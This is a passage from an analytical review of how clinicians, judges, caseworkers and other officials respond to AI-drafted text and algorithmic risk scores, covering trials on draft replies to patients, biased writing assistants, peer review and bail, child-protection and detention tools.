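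Doctors can also underuse a good model. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reports, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The discounting view explains this result better than the anchoring view, although the physicians had to decide what to ask the model rather than just review a finished diagnosis.

### Why the percentages seem to disagree

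Earlier reviews of computer advice for clinicians reported that wrong advice overturned a right answer in 6% to 11% of cases. Like the 7% in the pathology experiment, this is a share of all cases, including those with good advice. That denominator explains much of the gap between these rates and larger effects, such as a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% or radiologists adopting up to 80% of a list's wrong diagnoses.

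Three quantities determine the share of all cases in which wrong advice overturns a right answer:

share of all cases = share with wrong advice × share of those that the clinician would have got right alone × share of those right answers that the advice overturns

In the mammography experiment, the advice was wrong in 30% of cases. Suppose the least experienced radiologists would have got 80% of those cases right on their own, and the wrong advice reduced this to 20% by overturning three-quarters of their right answers. Wrong advice would then have overturned a right answer in 18% of all cases (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.75). For the most experienced radiologists, a fall from 82% to 46% gives 11%, which is within the range from the earlier reviews. If the advice had been wrong in only 5% of cases and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the shares would have been 3% and about 2%.

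These calculations assume that the radiologists would have done as well alone as they did with correct suggestions, which probably makes the harm look too large. But the calculations show that a low percentage of all cases doesn't mean reviewers are good at catching errors, because the advice may just have been wrong less often.

The family doctors' results also give three very different figures. Doctors agreed with 56% of the wrong suggestions they saw. Seeing a wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points. If the assistant was wrong in 40% of consultations, the extra agreements would occur in about 7% of all consultations. Even the 7% figure could overstate the number of right answers lost, because some of the doctors would have given a different wrong diagnosis without the assistant.

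The 17-point figure matters most to a patient whose doctor has just read a wrong suggestion, because it estimates how much the suggestion raises the chance of that mistake. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the share of all consultations, along with the share in which good advice corrected a mistake. The 56% is the easiest of the three figures to collect but the least useful, because it includes errors the doctors would have made anyway.

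## Whether editors of a drafted text keep its content

A doctor can accept or reject a wrong diagnosis as a whole, but a drafted letter also includes choices about which facts to mention, in what order, and what to conclude. An official might correct the number of hours in a home care letter and leave the rest alone, even if the draft omits a relative whom the official would have mentioned first when writing from scratch.

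Omissions may be harder to correct than false sentences, because to notice one the reviewer has to think of the missing sentence unprompted or go back to the file. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) make this point in *For the record*, a review of systems that listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. They cite evidence that these systems invented about 1.5% of the sentences in their notes and left out about 3.5% of the sentences in the conversation. If uncorrected, 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. That works out at about 6.5 serious inventions per 1,000 sentences of notes and 5.8 serious omissions per 1,000 sentences of conversation. Conversations usually contain more sentences than the notes on them, so omissions may well account for more of the serious errors.

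What a draft leaves out also depends on who or what wrote it. O'Kane and colleagues report that when different systems drafted notes on the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent. If doctors mostly keep what the draft says, a patient's record will partly depend on which product the clinic bought.

In direct comparisons, AI systems left out less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant or invented detail. A draft with gaps can therefore still be more complete than the note its reviewer would have written. An omission in the draft does harm only when the reviewer would have included the missing fact if writing without the draft.

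Review removes some errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a note can read well with a symptom missing, so reviewers may find omissions harder to catch than misheard words, which often look wrong in their sentences.

Translators do a similar job, called post-editing, when they correct a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. They can find omissions by comparing the two texts sentence by sentence, because a translation should contain everything in the original. An official can't check a letter this way, because even a perfect one-page letter leaves out most of a hundred-page file, and the official has to judge which omissions matter. Comparing the texts gives post-editors less protection against the machine's influence on wording, because the original gives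 them no reason to change a phrase that is accurate but not the one they would have chosen.

### Patient messages with planted errors

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use AI to help answer the messages patients send their doctors through a hospital website. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies.

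*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, by the PcMED Project, reports on a study of 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

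At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed about two-thirds of them. Only one corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so for every error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in place. An office that counts edited drafts as properly reviewed would miss these cases.

The physicians missed the mistake in the medicine's name about as often as the more serious errors. In the experiment with emissions tables, by contrast, reviewers caught 82% of wrong digits. A physician who knows the medicine may read the intended name without seeing the typing mistake. But the physicians' experiment had only one example of each kind of error, so it can't show which kinds are hardest to catch.

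The study is also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 41% to 85%. The patients were fictitious, and physicians might be more careful with their own. More importantly, as in the emissions experiment, no group worked without drafts, so we can't tell how many of the errors the drafts caused. Physicians working alone would not have copied the typing mistake, but some might have given the same outdated vaccine advice or failed to recognise the child's condition.

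The physicians' opinions of the drafts did not reflect the risk. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 physicians had sent at least one reply containing an error.

### Edited replies and the doctors' own replies

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, compared drafts that doctors had edited with replies the same doctors had written alone. The language model GPT-4 wrote 100 fictional messages from cancer patients, which an oncologist edited to make them realistic. GPT-4 also drafted a reply to each message. Six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital first answered 26 messages each as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's replies until they were fit to send.

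The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Treating length as the estimate gives the draft a weight of (160 − 34) / (169 − 34), or 0.93. Length is a crude measure because leaving harmless sentences in place takes no effort, so Chen and colleagues also looked at content. Two physicians who had not written or edited any of the replies recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply included, such as advice on self-care or an instruction to come in urgently.

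The mix of content in the edited replies differed significantly from that in the oncologists' own replies (p < 0.0001) but not from that in the drafts (p = 0.81). The second result does not prove that the edited replies and drafts had the same content. The test also compared overall totals, so it could miss changes in individual replies that cancelled out. Still, the edited replies were closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own replies.

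Some of this movement was probably an improvement. A doctor who writes 34 words may leave out advice on self-care because typing it takes too long, and may be glad to find it in the draft. The information view easily explains these additions.

It is a weaker explanation for what the edited replies left out. The drafts were less likely than the oncologists' own replies to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next. Because the edited replies had much the same content as the drafts, the oncologists seem not to have restored many of these instructions. They had already written their own replies, so they must have thought of them. They may have accepted the draft's assessment of the patient, or thought that its general advice to seek help if symptoms got worse was enough.

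The drafts also made the oncologists' replies more alike. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from 0.10 for replies the oncologists wrote themselves to 0.52 for drafts they edited. More consistent advice may benefit patients, unless the doctors all kept the same mistake from a draft.

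In 11 of 156 assessments, an oncologist judged that sending the draft unedited risked severe harm, and in one, death. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was, as were two of the four faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment.

### Drafts that doctors can leave unused

In ordinary practice, doctors seem to ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used drafts at a rate of 19.4%. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved its instructions to the model.

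The 19.4% figure is ambiguous because the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. It could be a share of all drafts, which would mean staff used the draft nearly every time they replied, or a share of replies, which would mean they used it about one time in five. The study describes use as low, which suggests the figure is a share of replies.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar rates in other live systems, from 12% in one pilot to about 36% in the last phase of another. In the second pilot, 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing, far below the 35% to 45% in Biro and colleagues' experiment.

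Doctors often have good reason to write a reply from scratch, because they know things about the patient that the model doesn't, though the discounting view can also explain this low use. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, an early pilot in which average use was 20%, notes that the model had only limited information from the patient's record. The increase in use in New York after better instructions also suggests that staff responded to the quality of the drafts.

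Doctors who use a draft don't necessarily keep its medical content. Hu and colleagues describe replies from a UC San Diego study in which physicians kept the pleasantries but substantially changed the rest. That study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, covered 122 physicians. Those with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, saved no time replying and sent longer replies.

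*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of each draft clinicians at a Dutch hospital kept. The clinicians saw the patient's message and a draft, and could start from either the draft or a blank page. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but kept a substantial part of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. The typical reply in that quarter contained 86% of the draft's words, compared with 16% for replies started from a blank page. As in the judge-adviser experiments, many people took either most of the suggestion or very little of it.

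Overlap in wording measures influence imperfectly, because changing one word can reverse a piece of advice. In one case, most of what mattered to the patient was in the doctor's changes. The draft told the patient, who had recently had norovirus, to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The doctor's reply repeated that the virus can remain contagious for three weeks, but advised waiting four and explained what would happen if the result was high.

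A doctor can also use an idea from a draft without copying any of its words. Clinicians at the Dutch hospital saw the draft before choosing to start from a blank page, so it may have influenced even the replies they wrote from scratch.

#### Voluntary use and compulsory review

Doctors who can ignore a draft will tend to use the ones that already say what they wanted to say. A close match between the draft and the final reply then shows that the doctor chose a suitable draft, not that the draft changed the doctor's mind. When reviewers have to deal with every draft, they also review the unsuitable ones, so more of the drafts they review can cause harm.

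Suppose a clinic receives 100 messages and ten of the drafted replies contain a serious error. If doctors must edit every draft and miss two-thirds of the errors, about seven patients will receive a faulty reply. If doctors use only one draft in five, and choose without regard to quality, they will use two of the faulty drafts and send one or two of the errors. Voluntary use reduces the number of errors from drafts even if doctors are no better at spotting them. (They may, of course, make other errors in the replies they write themselves.)

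Choosing drafts well would reduce the number further, but doctors may choose for the wrong reasons. The New York staff preferred concise drafts with a lot of information. Doctors could prefer a draft because it is short, even when it is short because it leaves out a warning.

The protection also depends on use staying low. At the Dutch hospital, gastroenterologists started from the draft in 30% of their replies and neurologists in 95%. When nearly every reply starts from the draft, optional use may be much like compulsory review.

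A caseworker who has to approve or amend every drafted decision is in much the same position as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study. But the people in these studies were health professionals, not caseworkers or judges, so the comparison has limits. Officials often have to give reasons that an applicant can challenge, which could make them read a draft more closely, or make them more reluctant to give up reasons that someone has already written.

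### A report read before the consultation

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's reports influenced specialists' notes, using a randomised trial with real patients. The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 participants (patients or their carers) at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three groups, participants first talked to the chatbot, which asked about the patient's medical history and wrote a report for the specialist with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. In the third group, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

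Specialists read the chatbot's reports for an average of 15 seconds. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without help from staff, compared with 4.4 minutes without the chatbot.

Tao and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell from specialists' notes which of them had received a chatbot report. The classifier did little better than guessing (p = 0.81). They also found no significant differences in five areas, including diagnoses, tests and treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting the AI's content.

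The result is reassuring about some kinds of influence. If the reports had made specialists order more scans for everyone or write in the chatbot's style, the classifier should have had something to detect. But it could easily miss influence that differs from patient to patient. Suppose the reports wrongly suggest asthma for ten patients with bronchitis and bronchitis for ten patients with asthma, and the specialists follow every suggestion. Twenty patients will have the wrong diagnosis, but the notes as a whole will contain the usual number of asthma and bronchitis diagnoses.

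The diagnoses in the reports and notes matched, or the report included an acceptable alternative, in 66.7% of cases, and the figures for medical history and tests were similar. Most of the remaining notes were blank, and the report and notes disagreed outright in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. Where they could be compared, they therefore agreed at least 92% of the time.

This doesn't show that specialists copied the reports either, because they might often have agreed with them anyway. Tao and colleagues could not measure how often, because patients in the comparison group never talked to the chatbot. The team could have had every patient use it and hidden some of the reports from the specialists, much as researchers hid the AI assistant's suggestions in the trial with Spanish family doctors.

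Of the 111 specialists, 63 both found the chatbot useful for making decisions and named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. The diagnoses therefore probably affected at least some of their decisions.

The trial also differs from a test of drafts because the specialists met the patients and wrote their own notes. A 15-second look at a report gives someone information but no text to edit. Requiring reviewers to write the final document themselves may therefore weaken a draft's influence, although only a trial that compared this with editing the draft could show it.

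### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

A draft may change its editor's opinions as well as the text they send. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions one word at a time by pressing a key.

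The assistant used the language model GPT-3. For some participants, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and for others, that it is bad. In early trials, the model's suggestions had tended to shift toward the writer's view when the writer strongly disagreed, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's last sentence. This kept the suggestions on the assigned side even if the writer argued for the other.

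The suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, which 500 other people rated sentence by sentence. They also shifted participants' answers to a later survey about social media. The researchers separated the main survey question from the writing task so that participants would be less likely to guess the expected answer. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the assistant's bias and that the team found the same kind of influence with a second topic.

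Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong bias and a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so their experiment shows what a slanted assistant can do under favourable conditions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding to more divisive subjects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and standardised testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved in the direction of the assistant's bias.

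In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people were randomly assigned to hear more about one side of a debate. The two groups moved apart on the same question, so they can't both have moved closer to the right answer. Some writers may have changed their minds because a suggestion contained a good argument, but their likely mistake was treating a one-sided set of arguments as a fair sample.

People may come to believe the arguments because they wrote them down, apart from any effect of reading the suggestions. Testing this would require another group that only read the suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still have little detailed understanding of how biased suggestions affect a text by introducing new ideas.

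If the same thing happens to officials, a slanted template could affect decisions made without a draft. An official who has edited fifty letters that emphasise falls might start to look for falls in every file. Participants in these experiments answered survey questions about general opinions soon after writing, so the results don't establish whether a shift would last or carry over to individual cases.

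Writing assistants can also make a text less opinionated. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a language model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and 28 of the 55 generated little or none of their text with it. People with no firm opinion may simply have been more willing to let the model write the essay.

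Abdulhai and colleagues also had language models revise 86 essays that students had written in 2021. The revisions changed the meaning even when the researchers asked only for grammatical corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the corrected version, America was not ready because "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The model had removed the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so that it no longer supported the conclusion. Anyone who asks a model to polish a text is then reviewing a new draft, and an error may be harder to spot among words they remember writing.

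### Language models in scientific reviewing

Abdulhai and colleagues found that peer reviews written by language models for a leading machine learning conference in 2026 gave papers scores a full point higher on average than reviews written by people. The models may have been more generous, but the reviewers who let a model write their reviews may also have been more lenient themselves or received better papers.

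Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning rules about language models at another large machine learning conference, ICML 2026. One rule banned the models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to assess a paper or draft any part of the report. The experiment therefore tested the effect of limited assistance, not of a finished draft.

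The researchers took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6. Reports under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers overseeing the process rated them slightly higher.

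Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned individual reviewers to the two policies and compared their reports on the same 940 papers. The average difference in scores was 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. This rule-breaking makes the two groups more alike, which can hide an effect.

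The size of the effect this comparison could miss depends on how much the policies changed reviewers' behaviour. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, a program that detects AI-written text classified 48% of the reports under the ban as fully human, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If the policy affected only 13 in every 100 reports, AI involvement could have changed their scores by about half a point in either direction without a detectable overall difference (0.07 / 0.13). In the survey, however, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. Based on that difference, the average effect on the affected reports was probably no more than about 0.1 points.

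The two measures differ partly because a reviewer can use a model to understand a paper without leaving a trace in the report. The experiment gives good evidence that this kind of help has little effect on scores. Its evidence on drafting is much weaker, because both policies banned drafting and the experiment did not randomly assign who broke the ban.

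## Whether officials follow algorithmic risk scores in real cases

Courts, child protection agencies and immigration authorities have given officials risk scores for years, so researchers can study how the scores affect real decisions. A risk score is a number, calculated by software from a person's records, that estimates how likely an event is, such as a defendant missing a court date. Some systems also turn the score into a recommendation, such as releasing the defendant without bail. This recommendation is a very short draft that the official can approve or override.

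### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether officials who accept a recommendation are deferring to it or would have made the same decision without it. The rate can also fall because the software has changed. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) overrode nearly 22% of their tool's recommendations in its first year. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, they overrode 7.6%. The officers may have come to trust the tool more, or its new recommendations may have matched their own judgments more often.

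A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured agreement with recommendations that the judge had not seen. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime, and a formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a random half. Kosuke Imai and colleagues first analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which calls it the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The table uses case counts from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

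| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge released the person on a signature when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the tool three-quarters of the time when shown its recommendation, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5), which removed about a fifth of the disagreements. The effect doesn't show up in the overall bail rate because the judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

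It is harder to find out whether the recommendations improved the decisions, because nobody can observe whether a person who had to post bail would have offended if released without it. Random assignment partly solves this. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without recommendations, the judge releases 750 on a signature, of whom 100 offend and 650 don't. With recommendations, the judge releases 745, of whom 97 offend and 648 don't. The second group has 3 fewer mistaken releases. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would not offend, so releasing 2 fewer of them means that 2 more had to post bail unnecessarily. The second group therefore has 1 fewer error overall, although the total in each group is unknown.

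Using this logic, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Always following the tool would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring bail from people who would not have offended.

This result gives each view a little support. The recommendations pulled decisions towards them, as the anchoring view predicts, but only slightly. The judge rejected many of them, as the discounting view predicts, but was right not to follow them all. The information view correctly predicts a limited response to a weak tool, but it also suggests there should have been some improvement. Perhaps the recommendations mattered mostly when either choice was defensible. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing in which the court official called the decision "a close call"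 and followed the PSA.

### Scores that help without pulling

In a second randomised trial, showing officials the score improved outcomes without moving their decisions closer to it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a Colorado county where teams of about six social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. The algorithm relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

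If the score had anchored the teams, they should have investigated more children with high scores and fewer with low ones. They did neither, and the overall rate of investigation also stayed the same. (An earlier draft of the paper had reported that investigations followed the score slightly less closely when teams could see it. Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose cases went to meetings where nobody opened the tool, and removed them.)

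Yet children whose teams could see the score had 29% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. This comparison uses the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year. The standard error implies a 95% interval for the reduction of about 6% to 51%, so the true benefit could be much smaller than 29%.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. In their notes, teams with the score paid more attention to what was new in the call, to every child in the report and to which adult had custody. They also seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on more of the children they visited, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to somewhat less harm, although the second difference was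 borderline significant.

The information view explains this trial best, provided that people can use information without moving towards the suggestion. The weight of advice measures only that movement, so it would not capture such a benefit. A home care official might likewise read a draft's summary of the medical history, look more closely at the applicant's current needs, and make a better award that is no closer to the one in the draft.

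A newer trial did find that officials moved towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score for some of 4,752 child referrals. With the score, supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The score's influence was therefore at least partly useful, which supports the information view over the discounting view. But fewer reports don't prove that every extra placement was right, because taking a child out of a home can prevent further reports even if a less drastic service would have been enough.

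### What screeners did with miscalculated scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how child protection workers respond when scores are wrong. The county introduced a similar 20-point score in August 2016 to help hotline screeners decide which calls to investigate. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the system marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later found that the system had filled in some of the model's inputs incorrectly, often as zero, so screeners had seen the wrong score for some families.

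De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and analysed decisions on 11,802 referrals. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the system had marked by mistake. The 66% includes the mistakes, so the difference between correctly and wrongly marked calls must have been larger than 9 points.

The screeners did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those who should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations support these choices, since caseworkers provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

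This is good evidence that screeners didn't follow the scores blindly, but it doesn't show that wrong scores had no influence. Most of the errors were small, so a family wrongly marked as mandatory usually still had a fairly high true score. To find out how many unnecessary investigations the mark caused, one would need to know how often screeners would have investigated the same families without it.

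The comparison over time is also hard to interpret. Among families whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. But they found that, once the tool was in use, screeners investigated these families about equally often whatever score they saw. If so, the displayed score can't have caused the rise by itself. The tool may have encouraged screeners to examine family records more closely, or the study may have included too few badly underscored families to reveal a difference.

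De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners caught so many errors because they had heard the call, could still open the original records, and had learned to decide without a score. The system also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the records. A written draft can discourage checking in the same way, because it presents only part of the file, which a reviewer may take as sufficient.

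### Changing the recommendation while the cases stay the same

Comparing cases before and after a policy change can also reveal a recommendation's influence, provided that the cases are similar. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores in sentencing. In the 2019 version, they reported that the scores lengthened sentences for high-scoring defendants and shortened them for low-scoring ones, although judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

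The sentences moved in the direction that both the anchoring view and the information view predict, and the fading influence fits the discounting view. But Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge might accept the prediction that a young defendant is likely to reoffend but reject the recommendation because a long sentence would be unfair.

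A change in Kentucky's bail system helps separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk score. Judges setting bail already saw a score for each defendant, and in June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, an economics newsletter entry, 2023). Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. These are relative increases, so a 40% rate of lenient decisions would rise to between 52% and 56%.

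The simple version of the information view can't explain this, because the recommendation added nothing to the prediction that judges already had. Judges may have learned something else from it, namely what the court system wanted. Albright suggests that it also protected them, because if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation is easier to defend than one who acted alone. In that case, the Kentucky judges could have changed their decisions without changing their opinions of the defendants, unlike the family doctors in Iowa, who changed their estimates after seeing an anchor but not their treatment.

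*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found a similar response among officials with much less independence. On June 5, 2017, ICE changed its risk assessment tool so that it could no longer recommend release, only detention or referral to a supervisor. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. The share of people whom officers and supervisors released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%.

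Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often after the change, even though the recommendation had become nearly automatic and therefore carried much less information about the person. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release. This looks like anchoring, but the officers may simply have understood that their employer wanted more detentions. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of other changes to the tool's risk scores.

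ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, while the Dane County judge overrode about a quarter of all recommendations. Yet in both places the software changed about 5% of decisions. The two interventions were different, so the similarity is partly a coincidence, but it shows that the override rate is a poor measure of the software's influence.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

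Officials who override a tool may be correcting its mistakes or adding their own. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges in a US city and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and the judge detains 10 of them. These overrides are no better than random if those 10 would have broken the conditions of release about as often as the other 90.

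This is the strongest field evidence for the discounting view, since 90% of these judges were rejecting recommendations without knowing anything useful that the algorithm had missed. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A ban on overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best.

The result seems to contradict the Dane County trial, where the tool alone did worse than the judge. But the courts used different tools, and Grimon and Mills point out that the Dane County trial involved only one judge. That judge could have been one of the exceptions. The Dane County recommendations also came from a formula that included the county's tolerance for risk, so they could be too strict even if the underlying scores were accurate.

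Judges' willingness to follow an algorithm can also depend on their own circumstances. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined judges who faced competitive partisan elections. These judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm was no more informative in the weeks before an election, and judges saw the evidence in the same order as before. Fear of blame therefore explains the change more easily than inference or the order of evidence does.

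### Polish job centres

Poland's profiling of unemployed people is a well-known case in which staff rarely changed a computer's classification. Job centres began using the system in 2014. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the software assigned the person to one of three profiles. The German research institute HIIG reports that 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and those in the third had access to the least. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that people had no right to appeal against their profile.

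The clerks' compliance did not reflect confidence in the system. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decisions, cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The information view therefore explains little of the clerks' compliance, and the discounting view would predict far more overrides than occurred.

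*How context matters* (2025) argues that research on such systems has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the circumstances in which staff work. Its study of the Polish system identifies policy, the organisation, professional roles and the technology itself as influences on how staff supervise an algorithm. The rules tied help to the profile, so a clerk who changed a profile also changed what the unemployed person could receive, and might have to defend that choice. Clerks who left the profile alone could attribute the decision to the computer, and the unemployed person could not appeal. These arrangements probably discouraged clerks from changing a profile even when they were sure it was wrong.

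The record of overrides may also have missed some disagreement. During the interview, clerks chose from fixed lists of answers, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could have chosen a different answer to get a better profile, and the file would have shown no override.

### Who departs from the score, and for whom

Officials who override a tool aren't consistently harsher or more lenient than its recommendation. The Virginia and ICE figures below come from Hausman, and the Dane County figures come from the trial's case counts.

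| Officials | Share of lenient recommendations overridden | Share of severe recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County judge, bail | 11% | 48% |
| Virginia judges, alternatives to prison | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers before June 2017, detention | Well over half | Almost none |

The Dane County judge was more lenient than the tool, while the Virginia judges and ICE officers were usually stricter. A general distrust of algorithms would not produce such one-sided overrides. Officials seem to override the tool when it conflicts with their own standards or their employer's.

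The evidence on race is mixed, as it was in the Dutch experiments on selective adherence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier version of Albright's work, in which Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the tool more, which widened the racial gap statewide. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners applied the tool unequally to the disadvantage of Black families. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that scores widened disparities in Northampton County.

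In the Colorado trial, the score seems to have reduced a racial disparity. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but with it, the rates were about the same. The size of the change is very uncertain, because only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

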